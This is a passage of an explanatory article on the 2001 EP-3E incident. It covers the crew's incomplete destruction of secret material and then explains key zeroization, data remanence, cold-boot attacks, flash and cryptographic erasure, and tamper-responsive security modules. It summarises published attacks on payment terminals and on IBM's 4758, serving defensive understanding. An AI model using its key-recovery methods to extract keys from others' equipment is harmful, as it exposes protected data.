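The written rules were little help. NSA's basic security directive accepted any emergency method that made equipment unusable, but a computer that no longer starts may still have a readable drive. Another NSA manual gave detailed instructions for routine disposal of computer media but none for emergencies. The squadron's plan mentioned shredding, tearing, jettisoning and using an axe, without further instructions. A copy was aboard, with a checklist for each affected crew member, but nobody consulted it. The senior evaluator, the officer in charge of intelligence collection, decided there was no time to fetch it.

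Only one of the 24 crew members had taken part in an in-flight destruction drill. Fifteen had learned about the procedures without practising them, and eight had received no training in them. The squadron required its crews to practise before each deployment and at least once during it, but this crew had done neither. The squadron trained its people in the United States, while the communications operators belonged to another command and trained in Japan. A full EP-3E crew often met for the first time on its first mission.

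The crew had often practised preparing to bail out, and they did it well. The crew member who spoke to The Intercept recalled doing parachute drills "about a million times". The investigators argued that shock alone could not explain why the crew did so much worse at destroying sensitive material, and they named inadequate training as the primary cause of the losses.

### Packed for the wrong emergency

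Communication inside the aircraft broke down after the collision. The crew took off their headsets to put on parachutes and helmets, and noise from the damaged airframe made the loudspeakers almost unintelligible. Many never heard the order to begin destruction and started only when they saw others doing so. People in the rear cabin left their helmets unplugged from the intercom to move around, so they could not hear the pilots discussing Lingshui.

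Osborn told the senior evaluator in person that the aircraft would try to land, but the evaluator did not tell the rest of the crew. He had been breaking laptops with the axe himself and throwing material out of the hatch while three people held on to him so that he would not be pulled out. This left nobody to direct the work, so the cockpit crew, the radar operators and the communications operators acted separately. Someone in the cockpit grabbed the pilots' emergency checklists along with some classified papers and passed them back to be destroyed.

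The communications evaluator, who was responsible for most of the sensitive material that China later obtained, still expected to ditch. The communications team packed papers into locking satchels, put them in a cabinet, and stowed the analysis laptop in the galley. This was more reasonable than it now looks, because the squadron's plan said that classified material should go down with an aircraft that ditched in water more than 6,000 feet deep. If the aircraft was landing in hostile territory, the plan required the crew to destroy the material. Several people had doubts about packing it away, but none of them told the evaluator. Many of the crew learned that they were landing only when they saw land through a window or heard the landing gear come down.

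Osborn told everyone to strap in as the aircraft approached land, which ended most of the destruction. After landing, the crew stayed inside for about 26 minutes, with the engines running for about ten of them. About two dozen Chinese soldiers gathered outside but did not aim their weapons, and the crew tore up loose papers and tapes. Osborn and the senior evaluator assumed that the destruction was complete, and neither asked what was left or had anyone search the cabin. The communications evaluator knew that the satchels and computers were still aboard but did not tell them. Osborn left believing that only scraps and broken equipment remained.

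With a quick search, the crew could have found the undamaged laptop in the galley and tried to destroy its drives. They could also have torn up more of the paper. They would still have lost some material, because they could no longer drop anything into the sea.

### The radio that lost its frequencies

Some of the destruction also disrupted the crew's own communications. Someone cut the power to the satellite voice radio, which erased all the frequencies in its memory. The crew had also destroyed the document that listed the frequencies and the paper key for the radio. Emergency destruction also stopped transmissions on a second secure satellite link, where an operator had repeatedly tried to send the words "GOING DOWN", but nobody received the message.

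The crew got the voice radio working again after landing because the senior evaluator remembered the frequency and nobody had zeroized the radio's cipher device, which still held the key. They reported their position, spoke to American command centres, and then zeroized the device. If they had followed the destruction procedure more thoroughly, they could not have made that secure call. The U.S. Navy and NSA recommended that destruction plans list the communications equipment that crews should leave alone until they no longer need it.

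In a similar but smaller problem, the crew's destruction efforts cut power to a tape recorder, locking a 45-minute tape of intercepted communications inside. China returned the recorder without the tape.

### The laboratory re-enactment

The investigators wanted to know whether the crew's blows could have destroyed the data on the three communications computers. Staff at the Aberdeen Test Center obtained matching or similar machines and planned to do to them what the crew had apparently done to the originals. They filmed the tests and measured the shocks, and replaced the disks between stages to find out which blows did the most damage.

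The testers were to lift the rugged computer about five feet and throw it to the floor five times, then repeat the whole sequence. They were to knock the analysis laptop off a table so that it bounced on a chair, then lean it against a chair rail and have someone weighing 180 to 200 pounds stamp on it until it broke apart. They were to slam the supervisor's laptop face down on a table and then stamp on it.

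The damage to the three computers was not enough for the U.S. Navy and NSA to rule out data recovery from any of them. A laptop's drive may still be readable after the laptop has been broken apart.

The rugged computer's drive came back looking intact from the outside, but its platters, the spinning disks that store data, were shattered. In laboratory tests, the crew's method had not damaged the drive at all. The analysis laptop's case had no visible damage, but the drives inside were also shattered. The investigators concluded that China had copied the drives of both machines and then destroyed them. They thought China had probably done the same to the drive from the radar evaluator's laptop, which the recovery team found separated from its computer.

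The evidence that the captors broke the drives is stronger than the evidence that they copied them first. The physical condition of the two communications computers makes it very hard to attribute the damage to the crew. Copying is an inference from opportunity and motive, since China had the drives for weeks and would have had little reason to destroy them unread. Breaking them afterwards would also have made it harder for the Americans to find out what had been done with the data. Either way, the United States had to assume that the data was compromised.

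The laboratory plan says that someone stamped on the analysis laptop until it broke, but the account of the flight says that the crew stowed it undamaged. The laptop's case was intact when China returned it, so a crew member may have misremembered. The investigators gave this laptop as an example of how the crew's fading recollections could have distorted the findings if China had not returned certain equipment.

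Chinese engineers had closely examined the rest of the aircraft. The recovery team removed more than 500 pieces of equipment and inspected about 300 for tampering. The engineers had put one piece back upside down and left others without screws. On some circuit boards and chips, signs of their work were visible only under a microscope.

### How bad was the loss?

The U.S. Navy and NSA rated the damage by how hard it would be for American intelligence to recover. "Low" meant recovery with normal effort, "medium" meant significant damage that would take a concerted effort to repair, and "high" meant grave damage from which it could not recover. They gave a low rating to the loss of cipher equipment and keys and to the overall damage to American signals intelligence against China. They rated the damage to tactical signals intelligence, the kind that aircraft and ships collect, medium.

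These ratings assumed that China would fully exploit everything it had captured, but they do not measure how much China learned. Even if a captor read every file on a laptop, the rating would still be medium as long as American analysts could adapt to whatever the captor changed as a result.

The investigators found that the crew revealed no secrets about codes or interception during their detention, and that their questioners concentrated on the collision and accepted even implausible answers. The Pueblo's technicians had faced much more expert questioning. Osborn, however, told The Intercept that the Chinese threatened to imprison the EP-3E crew indefinitely unless he let them question the intelligence operators. He said the operators still revealed nothing substantial.

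By July 2001, NSA had seen no change in Chinese or other foreign communications that it could trace to the loss. Jeffrey Richelson, an intelligence historian, told The Intercept that this was too soon to judge the real effect, and the investigators expected that it might take several years. They also thought China might learn from how the United States generated keys and made its cipher devices fail safely, and use the same techniques to protect its own messages. NSA's deputy director had expressed a similar fear after the loss of the Pueblo.

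In 2010 the journalist Seymour Hersh claimed in the *New Yorker* that the loss had been much worse. He wrote that in late 2008 NSA picked up Chinese transmissions containing intercepted American messages, including plans for naval movements, and that officials connected this with the EP-3E. The Intercept points out that he did not explain why they made that connection. China could not have read 2008 traffic with the captured keys, because the United States had replaced them in April 2001. Knowledge of the cipher devices might have helped with some other attack, but Hersh's claim is not good evidence that it did.

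### Was there enough time?

The U.S. Navy and NSA concluded that the crew had enough time to jettison all the sensitive material, meaning the computers, tapes and papers that people had carried aboard. The crew could not have jettisoned the equipment built into the aircraft, and they could not have destroyed it properly with a hatchet.

It is convincing for those items. The hatch was already open, and the crew had thrown two laptops and the box of keys through it. The communications team had gathered many of their papers into satchels. They needed a few more minutes at the hatch and a clear message that the aircraft was going to land. But the crew also had to prepare for three different emergencies in less than half an hour, and two of those preparations, for bailing out and for ditching, were supposed to save their lives. The squadron's plan put the crew's safety ahead of destruction.

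The investigators visited other American units to see whether they were better prepared. Army RC-7 reconnaissance aircraft had a destruction checklist at every position, and each operator reported to a supervisor when finished. Lone intelligence operators on Air Force special operations aircraft carried little and printed their working notes on water-soluble paper. In an emergency they were supposed to destroy their laptop drives with an axe or a 9 mm pistol. Army and Marine teams on the ground used thermite grenades. But Air Force RC-135 crews, who flew missions much like the EP-3E's, did not practise destruction before or during flights either.

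### Equipment designed to be lost

Better training would have reduced the losses, but the investigators also wanted to depend less on what a crew could do in an emergency. They contrasted two approaches within NSA. Its cipher designers assumed that a captor would get the machine, so they relied on keys that changed daily and could be replaced quickly. The intelligence side followed a "no compromise" principle, under which people had to protect the material at all times and destroy it if it was in danger. If they failed to destroy it, nothing else protected it.

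The U.S. Navy and NSA thought the "no compromise" principle belonged to a time when secrets were in hardware and on paper. By 2001 much of an aircraft's intelligence capability was in software, which a captor could copy in full from a single surviving drive. They recommended encrypting the data so that a captured laptop would be useless and developing faster ways to overwrite disks, though crews would still destroy equipment when they could.

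Overwriting disks was too slow at the time. An RC-135 supervisor could start overwriting every loaded disk with a single command, but this took about three hours. The goal was less than 30 minutes, about as long as the EP-3E stayed in the air after the collision. With cryptographic erasure, the crew would only have had to destroy an encryption key.

Even with disk encryption, the crew's actions would have mattered. The laboratory procedure assumed that the two communications laptops had been switched on with a user logged in. If they were in that state on the aircraft, encryption might not have protected them until someone shut them down, because a running computer keeps the key in its memory. Shutting down a laptop is much easier than smashing its drive, but someone has to remember to do it, or the machine has to do it automatically.

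Analysis software is also an irreplaceable secret, so its encryption has to withstand a captor's attacks for as long as the software remains valuable, which may be many years.

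## How are secrets erased electronically, and what survives?

The crew of the EP-3E could not reliably destroy a laptop drive with a hatchet, but they zeroized sixteen cipher devices in the little time they had, and investigators called the zeroization fully effective. Whether zeroization is fully effective depends on the kind of memory that held the keys, how long the keys had been there, and how the device erased them.

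### Zeroization, step by step

A device can only use a key that it holds somewhere in readable form. Security hardware usually keeps its keys in memory that needs constant power, inside an enclosure that detects tampering (Skorobogatov, 2002, *Low temperature data remanence in static RAM*). An ordinary computer keeps the key to an encrypted disk in its main memory while the disk is in use. Some drives encrypt everything themselves and store the key on the drive, often encrypted under a second key. Copies of a key may also be in backups or in files saved after a crash, and the designer has to know about all of them.

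AudioCodes' *FIPS-Related CLI Commands*, a manual for telephone-network equipment, lists several triggers for erasure: an operator's command, switching the device's high-security mode on or off, and a failed security test. Sensors that detect an intruder can also trigger it.

The AudioCodes device first wipes all its secrets, then its core dump (a copy of working memory saved when the device crashes), then any saved snapshots, and finally restarts. This order is sensible for an emergency because if somebody cuts the power halfway through, the device has already erased the original keys, though a copy may remain in the core dump.

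The company blog post *Tidying Up* summarizes the erasure rules in FIPS 140-3, the current US government standard for cryptographic equipment. The device must overwrite every secret with zeros, ones or random data, and must treat the erased values as inaccessible. Otherwise it might go on encrypting messages with a key made entirely of zeros. It must also erase any checksums it calculated from the secrets, since an attacker could use a checksum to test guesses at a key, and it must signal to the user whether the erasure finished.

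That signal is the usual way to verify an erasure, but it does not prove that the erasure was complete. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, July 2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a sample statement that a drive manufacturer might give its customers. If the hypothetical drive finds a defect where it stores a key, it tries to rewrite that location, continues, and reports success as long as everything else worked. A customer who saw only the success message would not know that part of a key might still be there. In a capture, the signal also appears on a device that the owner no longer has.

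### Static memory in the cold

Some tamper-responsive devices cut power to the key memory or connect its supply pin to ground instead of overwriting the keys. This works only if the contents disappear before anyone can reach the chip and power it up again. Data remanence, the traces that remain in a memory after erasure or loss of power, can defeat this method.

The memory that holds the secrets is usually static RAM, which keeps its contents without refreshing as long as it has power. In the 1980s, engineers found that it could keep them for seconds or minutes after losing power if it was colder than about −20 °C. Some manufacturers therefore added temperature sensors that trigger zeroization below that point.

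Skorobogatov tested whether the −20 °C rule still held for the chips of 2000. He bought eight types, made between 1987 and 2000. At each temperature he filled a chip with all zeros or all ones, cut the power, waited, switched it on again and counted the bits that had kept their value. He did this once with the supply pin disconnected and once with it grounded.

At room temperature with the pin disconnected, the chips' retention times ranged from 37 milliseconds to 13.1 seconds. With the pin grounded, they ranged from 12 milliseconds to 3.5 seconds. The chips that drew the least power generally kept their data longest. This is a problem because a low-power chip is the natural choice for a memory that has to run for years on a small battery.

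Some chips had to be at −50 °C or colder to keep 80 percent of their data for a minute. Others did so at temperatures well above −20 °C, where the usual sensor would not react. Skorobogatov writes that some managed a minute at room temperature, but this is hard to reconcile with the 13.1 seconds in his table. In *Hardware Security*, a poster showing the same measurements, he reports retention of up to 10 hours, depending on the temperature.

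He chose 80 percent because an attacker does not need every bit of a key. Suppose the attacker recovers a 128-bit key with 115 bits right and 13 wrong, without knowing which ones are wrong. The number of keys to try is the number of ways to choose 13 bits out of 128:

128! / (115! × 13!) ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁷

Ten thousand computers, each trying a billion keys a second, would get through these keys in about six hours. If only 103 bits are right, the number of keys to try rises to about 2.5 × 10²⁶. Skorobogatov says that an attacker with a hundred times the computing power would then need more than a million years, but his own figures give about 8,000. That is long enough to protect a key that the owner will replace tomorrow. But a further thousandfold increase in computing power would cut the time to about eight years, so a device that guards an irreplaceable secret needs a wider margin.

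Later chips also keep their data briefly after losing power. In *Data Remanence Vulnerabilities in Commercial SRAM at Low Temperature*, Hoque, Halseide and colleagues found almost 100 percent retention for up to 600 milliseconds at −25 °C. That is too short for an attacker to cut open an enclosure and move a chip, but it might be long enough to interrupt the power and restart the device with a different program.

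A device that overwrites its keys before losing power avoids this problem if it has enough stored energy to finish, but it may still leave a fainter trace. A memory cell that holds the same value for a long time changes physically, an effect known as burn-in or imprinting. *Lest We Remember* (Halderman, Schoen and colleagues, 2008) summarizes the work of the computer scientist Peter Gutmann, who recommended that a device should not keep a key in one memory location for more than several minutes. Moving the key around can keep it within that limit. A cipher device that holds the day's key in one place from morning to night exceeds the limit, and overwriting that key several times in an emergency, as the EP-3E's devices did, would not undo hours of physical change. How much a laboratory could read from such traces depends on the chip.

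### Cold-boot attacks

A computer's main memory is dynamic RAM, which stores each bit by charging or not charging a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the computer has to refresh every cell at intervals measured in milliseconds. Halderman and colleagues showed that data remains in this memory for a time after the computer is switched off. Most security experts had assumed that the leakage erased it almost at once.

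Researchers tested the memory of six personal computers made between 1999 and 2007. They filled part of the memory with a random-looking pattern, stopped refreshing it for various lengths of time, and counted the wrong bits. About half the bits in fully decayed memory would be wrong, since the other half would match the pattern by chance. At normal operating temperatures, complete decay took about 2.5 seconds in the fastest case and an average of 35 seconds in the slowest.

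They then sprayed the memory of four of the machines with upside-down cans of air duster, which cooled it to about −50 °C, and cut the power.

| Machine | Time without power | Wrong bits at operating temperature | Wrong bits at −50 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dell desktop, 1999 | 5 minutes | 50% | 0.000095% |
| Toshiba laptop, 2001 | 10 minutes | 50% | 0.000036% |
| Dell laptop, 2003 | 6 minutes | 42% | 0.00144% |
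| IBM laptop, 2006 | 80 seconds | 50% | 0.18% |

After a cooled memory module was removed from the 1999 desktop and left in liquid nitrogen for an hour, only 0.17 percent of the bits in the test region were wrong.

To read the memory, an attacker restarts the computer with a very small program that copies everything to a USB drive. If the operating system would erase its keys while shutting down, the attacker cuts the power instead. Some machines, mainly servers and expensive desktops, clear their memory whenever they start, but the attacker can move the cold modules to one that doesn't.

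Wrong bits are easier to correct here than in Skorobogatov's calculation. Encryption programs often expand a key into a longer series of values and keep the series in memory to save time. These values depend on one another, so an attacker can use some to correct errors in the rest. When 10 percent of the bits had decayed, Halderman and colleagues could reconstruct nearly any 128-bit key for AES, a widely used cipher, within a few seconds. Skorobogatov estimated that recovering a bare key with the same share of wrong bits would take six hours on 10,000 computers.

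The attack worked against several popular disk-encryption products, including Microsoft's BitLocker and Apple's FileVault. Locking the screen or putting the laptop to sleep did not prevent it. In BitLocker's basic mode, even switching the laptop off before the attack did not help, because the computer loaded the key at startup without asking for a password. Shutting a computer down is therefore safest if the crew does it a few minutes before capture and the computer needs a password to start.

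The exact times apply to the hardware of 2008. The newest machines in the experiment used DDR2 memory, and manufacturers have since moved on to DDR3, DDR4 and DDR5. In the tests, newer and denser memory generally decayed faster, which should make the attack harder. But manufacturers also have a reason to make memory hold data longer, because it then needs less refreshing and uses less power. Faster decay also gives little protection if the attacker can cool the chips first, as the 2006 laptop shows.

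### Why overwriting misses data on flash drives

Disks and flash drives keep their contents without power, so switching them off erases nothing. Organizations used to overwrite magnetic disks with different patterns in multiple passes, sometimes as many as 39. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against this because the extra passes add very little protection. A single pass normally hinders recovery even in an advanced laboratory, if the disk still works and the overwriting software can reach every part of it.

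Software cannot reach every part of a flash drive. Flash cells wear out with repeated writing, so the drive's controller spreads the writing across all of them and keeps some in reserve. When a computer overwrites a file, the controller usually puts the new data in different cells and leaves the old data in place until it needs the space. The address the computer uses for the file stays the same, and no ordinary command reaches the old copy. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of physical storage, of which the user can address only 900 GB. User data may be anywhere in the full 1,024 GB, so overwriting all 900 GB could still leave a large amount behind.

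Many drives have commands that erase all the cells, including those the user cannot address. These commands are much better than overwriting, but the owner has to trust that the manufacturer implemented them correctly. A crew with both an erase command and an axe should use the command first, because a drive that no longer responds cannot erase itself but may still hold readable data. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that cutting a drive or shooting a hole through it may leave portions that a laboratory can read. The Air Force operators whose instructions allowed them to destroy laptop drives with a pistol would have had this problem.

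### Erasing only the key

Speed is the main attraction of cryptographic erasure. Take a 20 GB disk and assume that a computer can overwrite it at 20 MB per second. That speed is an assumption for the sake of the example, not a measurement:

20,000 MB ÷ 20 MB per second = 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes

A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, so writing that much data at the same speed takes less than two millionths of a second. The drive needs longer than that to receive and process the command, but the whole operation still takes far less than a second. The gap widens as drives grow, because the key stays the same length. A 10 TB drive that writes at 200 MB per second, also an assumed speed, would need almost 14 hours to overwrite. The EP-3E had 29 minutes in the air after the collision, so its crew might have been able to overwrite the 20 GB disk if somebody had started promptly, but not the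 10 TB drive.

Cryptographic erasure works only if the drive encrypted the data before storing it. If someone turned encryption on later, unencrypted copies may remain in cells that the computer can no longer reach. A new laptop used unencrypted for its first week may have this problem. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against relying on cryptographic erasure when encryption was turned on after data was stored, or when nobody knows whether it was.

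The owner also has to erase every copy of the key. Organizations often keep a spare in case an employee forgets a password or a machine breaks down. A captor can't use a spare in a safe at headquarters unless they can obtain it, but they can decrypt the data if a spare is written on paper in the same aircraft. Encrypting a disk with a software program is riskier than using a drive that encrypts in hardware, because the program typically stores its keys where other software can read them. Chandramouli and Hibbard accept cryptographic erasure with such programs for uses like wiping a lost phone remotely, but they want a second method as well unless the organization is confident that it has protected the keys and destroyed all the copies.

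The encryption must also be strong, because once the key is erased, the data is only as safe as the weaker of the key and the cipher. Even a long key is weak if the device generated it from predictable numbers. Many drives encrypt the data with one key and then encrypt that key with a second. Erasing only the second key is enough if the first key was encrypted at least as strongly as the data.

NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, published in final form in September 2025 as Revision 2 of Special Publication 800-88, replaced the 2014 edition. For most kinds of erasure, the new edition refers readers to other standards, but it keeps and expands its own instructions for cryptographic erasure. It covers more types of keys and explains when organizations that manage keys outside the drive may use the method. For erasing the key, it refers readers to the zeroization rules in the international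 standard ISO/IEC 19790. BitRaser, a seller of erasure software, reports that the final text calls for a security strength of at least 128 bits. NIST writes for civilian agencies and anyone else who wants to use the guidelines. American military and intelligence systems can have stricter rules, including NSA's manual on destroying storage devices.

NIST also has ordinary disposal in mind, where an organization discards a drive and has time to check the paperwork. Capture is harder in one respect, because the captor can keep the encrypted data indefinitely and wait for a spare key to turn up or for someone to find a flaw in the cipher.

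### What the captor still has

Zeroization leaves the machine in working order. A captor can take it apart, trace its circuits and measure how it behaves. They can also use it with new keys if they work out how to load them. Erasing keys does not protect a secret that lies in the design of the hardware itself.

Some data may also survive on a drive even when the erasure works correctly. The sample drive in the NIST draft does not encrypt the small area it needs to start up, and it keeps its device logs after a cryptographic erasure. A captor can use such logs to learn when the owner used the equipment, and perhaps for what.

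A device also cannot erase information held elsewhere, such as printed documents, files on other machines or another station's copy of the same key. If a captor copies the memory before erasure begins, the captor still has the key, and the zeroized device looks the same as one whose memory was never copied.

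## How can hardware detect that it is being opened and respond in time?

The EP-3E's crew erased the keys in their cipher devices by hand. A tamper-responsive device has to erase its keys itself, perhaps months after its operators have left and with its main power off. Much of what the public knows about such devices comes from banking. Banks use them to store the keys that protect customers' PINs, partly because a dishonest employee could otherwise copy those keys.

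*Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, a 2001 University of Cambridge website by Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, describes the earliest of these security modules as little more than microprocessors in strong metal boxes. Opening the lid cut the power, which erased the keys from memory. An intruder could drill through the lid instead, so manufacturers added light sensors and tilt switches. Later they set the electronics in epoxy resin and hoped that somebody would notice any damage to it. But an intruder with a few minutes alone could scrape the resin away and connect a probe to the wiring. IBM then wound fine wire around an experimental module before embedding it in resin, so that anyone who dug through the resin would break the wire and trigger the erasure.

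### The layers of the IBM 4758

IBM's 4758, released in August 1997, was a secure coprocessor, a small computer on a plug-in card that ran programs and held keys where the owner of the host computer could not see them. *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*, by Smith, Perez and colleagues, reports that it earned the world's first certificate at Level 4, the highest level of the US government's standard for such devices.

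*Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (Smith and Weingart, 1998) describes a device with several layers of protection. The outermost was a grounded metal shield, which also reduced the radio signals that leaked from the electronics. Under it was a block of hard resin. Inside the resin, several layers of flexible sheet wrapped the electronics, and thin conducting lines zigzagged across each sheet. A monitoring circuit checked these lines for breaks, short circuits, changes in conductivity and accidental connections between adjacent layers.

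The lines contained no metal and closely resembled the resin physically and chemically. This made them hard to find, and a tool or solvent that removed the resin would probably damage them too.

When hardware has several layers of protection, an intruder must get through all of them unnoticed. If the chance of getting through each of four layers is 10 percent, and the chances are independent, the chance of getting through all four is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. In practice the chances are not fully independent, because someone who has learned to defeat the first layer knows something about the second.

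The 4758 kept its most important secrets in a small battery-powered static memory. When the monitoring circuit detected tampering, it connected the memory's power supply to ground, a technique called crowbarring. It also electrically disconnected the memory's data, address and control lines, because current through them might have kept the memory powered. Then it held the rest of the device in reset so that no program could run. The circuit erased the memory without using the main processor, which an intruder might have disabled before it finished overwriting the keys.

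The same battery powered the monitoring circuit and the key memory whenever the computer was off, so an intruder who removed it to disable the monitoring would also erase the keys.

The 4758 did not erase its programs, which were stored in flash memory, a type that takes much longer to erase than battery-backed memory. A program or file in flash was safe only if the owner had encrypted it with a key from the battery-backed memory.

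### Sensors that protect the erasure

Grounding the memory's power supply does not reliably erase the data under all conditions, because memory can retain data after it loses power (data remanence). An intruder could also induce processor errors to skip a security check. The 4758 had further sensors and circuits to counter both kinds of attack.

| Condition | How it could help an intruder | What the 4758 did |
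|---|---|---|
| Temperature below a set limit | The memory keeps its keys after losing power | Erased the keys |
| Strong ionizing radiation | The memory keeps its keys, and circuits may fail | Erased the keys |
| Supply voltage too high | The processor may make errors | Erased the keys |
| Supply voltage too low | The processor may make errors | Held the processor in reset |
| Temperature too high | The processor may make errors or suffer damage | Held the device in reset, and erased the keys above the storage limit |
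| Irregular clock signal | The processor may make errors | Used its own internally generated clock |

The device could not treat every abnormal reading as an attack. Its supply voltage dropped whenever somebody switched off the computer, so low voltage only stopped the processor. The software also inverted the stored bits from time to time to prevent burn-in.

### The race to the key memory

Once a tool touches the mesh, the owner keeps the secret if

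detection time + switching time + fading time < time the intruder needs to reach and read the memory

Fading time is how long the memory keeps its contents after the circuit grounds it. Suppose the mesh lies 5 mm above the memory chip and a drill advances at 10 mm per second. The drill then reaches the chip half a second after it touches the mesh. Among the chips that Skorobogatov grounded at room temperature, fading times ranged from 12 milliseconds to 3.5 seconds. The fastest chip would be empty long before the drill arrived, but the slowest would still hold its keys. To recover them, the intruder would have to connect to the chip and restore its power in the remaining three seconds, without having destroyed the chip.

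A patient captor could look for a way through the mesh that does not trigger the circuit, or use cold or radiation to slow the fading of data from memory, which is why the 4758 had sensors for both cold and radiation.

The smallest hole the mesh is sure to detect depends on the width of its lines and the gaps between them. If lines of width *w* cover the surface without gaps, any hole 2*w* wide must cut completely through at least one line. If the gaps are as wide as the lines, the hole must be 3*w* wide to be sure of doing so. A payment-industry standard sets a line width of 6 thousandths of an inch, about 0.15 mm, so a gapless mesh is sure to detect a hole of about 0.3 mm. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues argue in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* that an intruder could do little through a single hole of that size several millimetres deep. They estimate that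 a practical attack would need several such holes or one at least ten times as wide.

They also examined the IBM 4765, a successor to the 4758. Its mesh had four layers, with lines at most 0.3 mm apart on the most sensitive one, and was hard to see with X-rays. There were also light sensors inside. The layout of the lines differed from one device to the next, so a captor with several specimens could not take one apart to learn exactly where the lines ran in another.

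Smith and Weingart wrote that "no provably tamper-proof system exists" and expected the contest between designers and attackers to continue. They had not managed to defeat their own device, and Bond and Clayton knew of no physical attack on it in 2001. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since an intelligence service that had found an attack would have kept it secret. *Physical unclonable functions the future technology for physical security enclosures*, a 2019 talk at a camp run by the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, noted that people had recently questioned the security of some existing enclosures and that manufacturers had discontinued some of them.

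### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for security modules, takes its requirements from ISO/IEC 19790 (Federal Register, 2019). It covers software, user authentication, key management and physical security, and the physical requirements matter most against a captor.

| Level | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | An opaque covering, and seals or coatings that show tampering |
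| 3 | A strong enclosure or hard coating; erasure when someone opens a cover or door; sensors for abnormal temperature and voltage, or tests showing that these do not compromise security |
| 4 | An envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases the secrets; sensors for abnormal temperature and voltage; protection against deliberately induced errors |

Level 2 provides only tamper evidence. Fortezza, an encryption card that the US government promoted in the 1990s, had reached only this level when Smith and Weingart wrote. They did not trust tamper evidence even for commercial use. They feared that a skilled attacker could open a device, modify it and reassemble it well enough to fool trained analysts, or that the person checking the seal might be the attacker.

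Level 3 protects the obvious ways in, such as the lid, but an intruder may cut through a wall instead. Level 4 requires the device to detect intrusion from every side and to react to abnormal temperature and voltage. At Level 3, the manufacturer can instead show by testing that the device stays secure under those conditions.

Devices certified at the same level can differ greatly. Immler and colleagues compared the IBM 4765 with HP's Atalla module, which was certified at both Level 3 and Level 4 under the previous version of the standard. The only apparent difference between the two Atalla versions was that the Level 4 one erased its keys outside a certain temperature range. The Atalla's mesh was a single loop with lines and gaps 1 mm wide, so by the rule above it was certain to detect only holes at least about 3 mm wide. The IBM module had a much finer mesh and was also certified at Level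 4.

### What a certificate does not prove

A FIPS 140 certificate applies to one version of a module, within a boundary the manufacturer defined. It doesn't cover the application or system around the module, as Mariia Bakhtina of Masaryk University points out in Help Net Security's *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (2026). Her team matched known vulnerabilities to certified products other than smartcards and found that about six in ten of those vulnerabilities were disclosed after certification. Most of the team's data comes from another scheme, Common Criteria, so this share may not hold for FIPS modules. The team also found a network camera, certified under Common Criteria, whose documents assumed that its network connection was trustworthy, so the laboratory probably never tested that connection.

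According to NIST's *Validated Modules*, the standard also has no requirements about a supplier's ownership, reliability or reputation, and buyers have to consider these themselves. This matters for military equipment because someone who modifies a module before delivery may not need to capture it.

NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), a web page that the agency revised in November 2026, reports that the program has validated more than 5,000 modules since it began. Many of the certificates are for the previous version, FIPS 140-2. NIST stopped accepting modules for new FIPS 140-2 certificates in April 2022. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* gives the end of the transition as 21 September 2026 in one place and 22 September in another. Ivezic's *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (2026) reported on 21 September that the remaining certificates were moving to the historical list that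 day.

Federal agencies should not put modules with "historical" certificates in new systems, but they can still buy them for existing ones. The label does not mean that NIST has revoked the certificate. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, counted 854 records in a collection of FIPS 140-3 validations in December. Certification can be slow. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, released version 3.5 in April 2025, but its FIPS component received a certificate about 19 months later.

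According to NIST, the new version made few major technical changes. The September 2026 transition did not change how well existing enclosures resist drilling, so it affects what agencies may buy much more than what a captor can do.

### Attacks that set off no alarm

In 2008 Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson of Cambridge showed that they could defeat two leading payment terminals, where shoppers insert a bank card and type a PIN. Both had tamper-proofing mechanisms. ITPro's *Chip and PIN terminals hacked* quotes their conclusion that an attack that should have cost $25,000 took only a paperclip, a needle, a short wire and some imagination.

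The sensors protected the keys inside the terminal, but the researchers did not need to reach them. According to a page from the University of Cambridge, the card and the terminal exchanged the account details and the PIN unencrypted, so a tap on the line between them was enough. On one of the terminals, the researchers reached this line through a compartment that the manufacturer had provided for users.

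In *Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices* (2009), Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson blamed the certification process as well as the design. They had warned the industry in November 2007. When they later sent questions to the organizations involved, Ingenico, which made one of the terminals, did not reply.

Bond and Clayton attacked the 4758 through the banking software that IBM supplied for it, leaving the enclosure untouched. According to the University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, one insider with about 20 minutes of access and permission to combine parts of a key could obtain all the bank keys that the software held. The attack also required a $995 circuit board and about two days of computing.

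Banks split their most important keys into three parts and give each part to a different officer, so that no officer knows the whole key. But the software let a single officer change the final key by altering their own part. An officer could use this to create thousands of related keys and have the module encrypt the same known value with each one. Finding any one of these keys revealed the others. The officer could then make the module export its valuable keys encrypted with a key the officer knew.

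The related keys were important because they made the search much shorter. The keys belonged to DES, an old cipher with 2⁵⁶ possible keys. The $995 board could test about 33 million keys a second, so testing them all would have taken almost 70 years. By searching for any of 16,384 keys at once, the researchers reduced the average time between finds to

70 years ÷ 16,384 ≈ 37 hours

Clayton and Bond's *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys* describes an attack on the IBM 4758 in which an insider needed only one 10-minute session, and the searches took between 5 and 37 hours each. The device's Level 4 certificate did not cover the flaw that the attack exploited. IBM corrected the software in February 2002, and the attack no longer works.

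In both the terminal and 4758 attacks, the intruder did nothing that the device would detect as an attempt to break into the protected area. The 4758 attack matters more for captured equipment, because a captor may get a working module that will encrypt and decrypt for anyone who has the right password or finds a flaw in its software. The captor can then use the module's keys without knowing them. A module can require a login, but this does not help if the crew had already logged in or if the captor can force them to reveal the password.

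### Batteries, heat and cables

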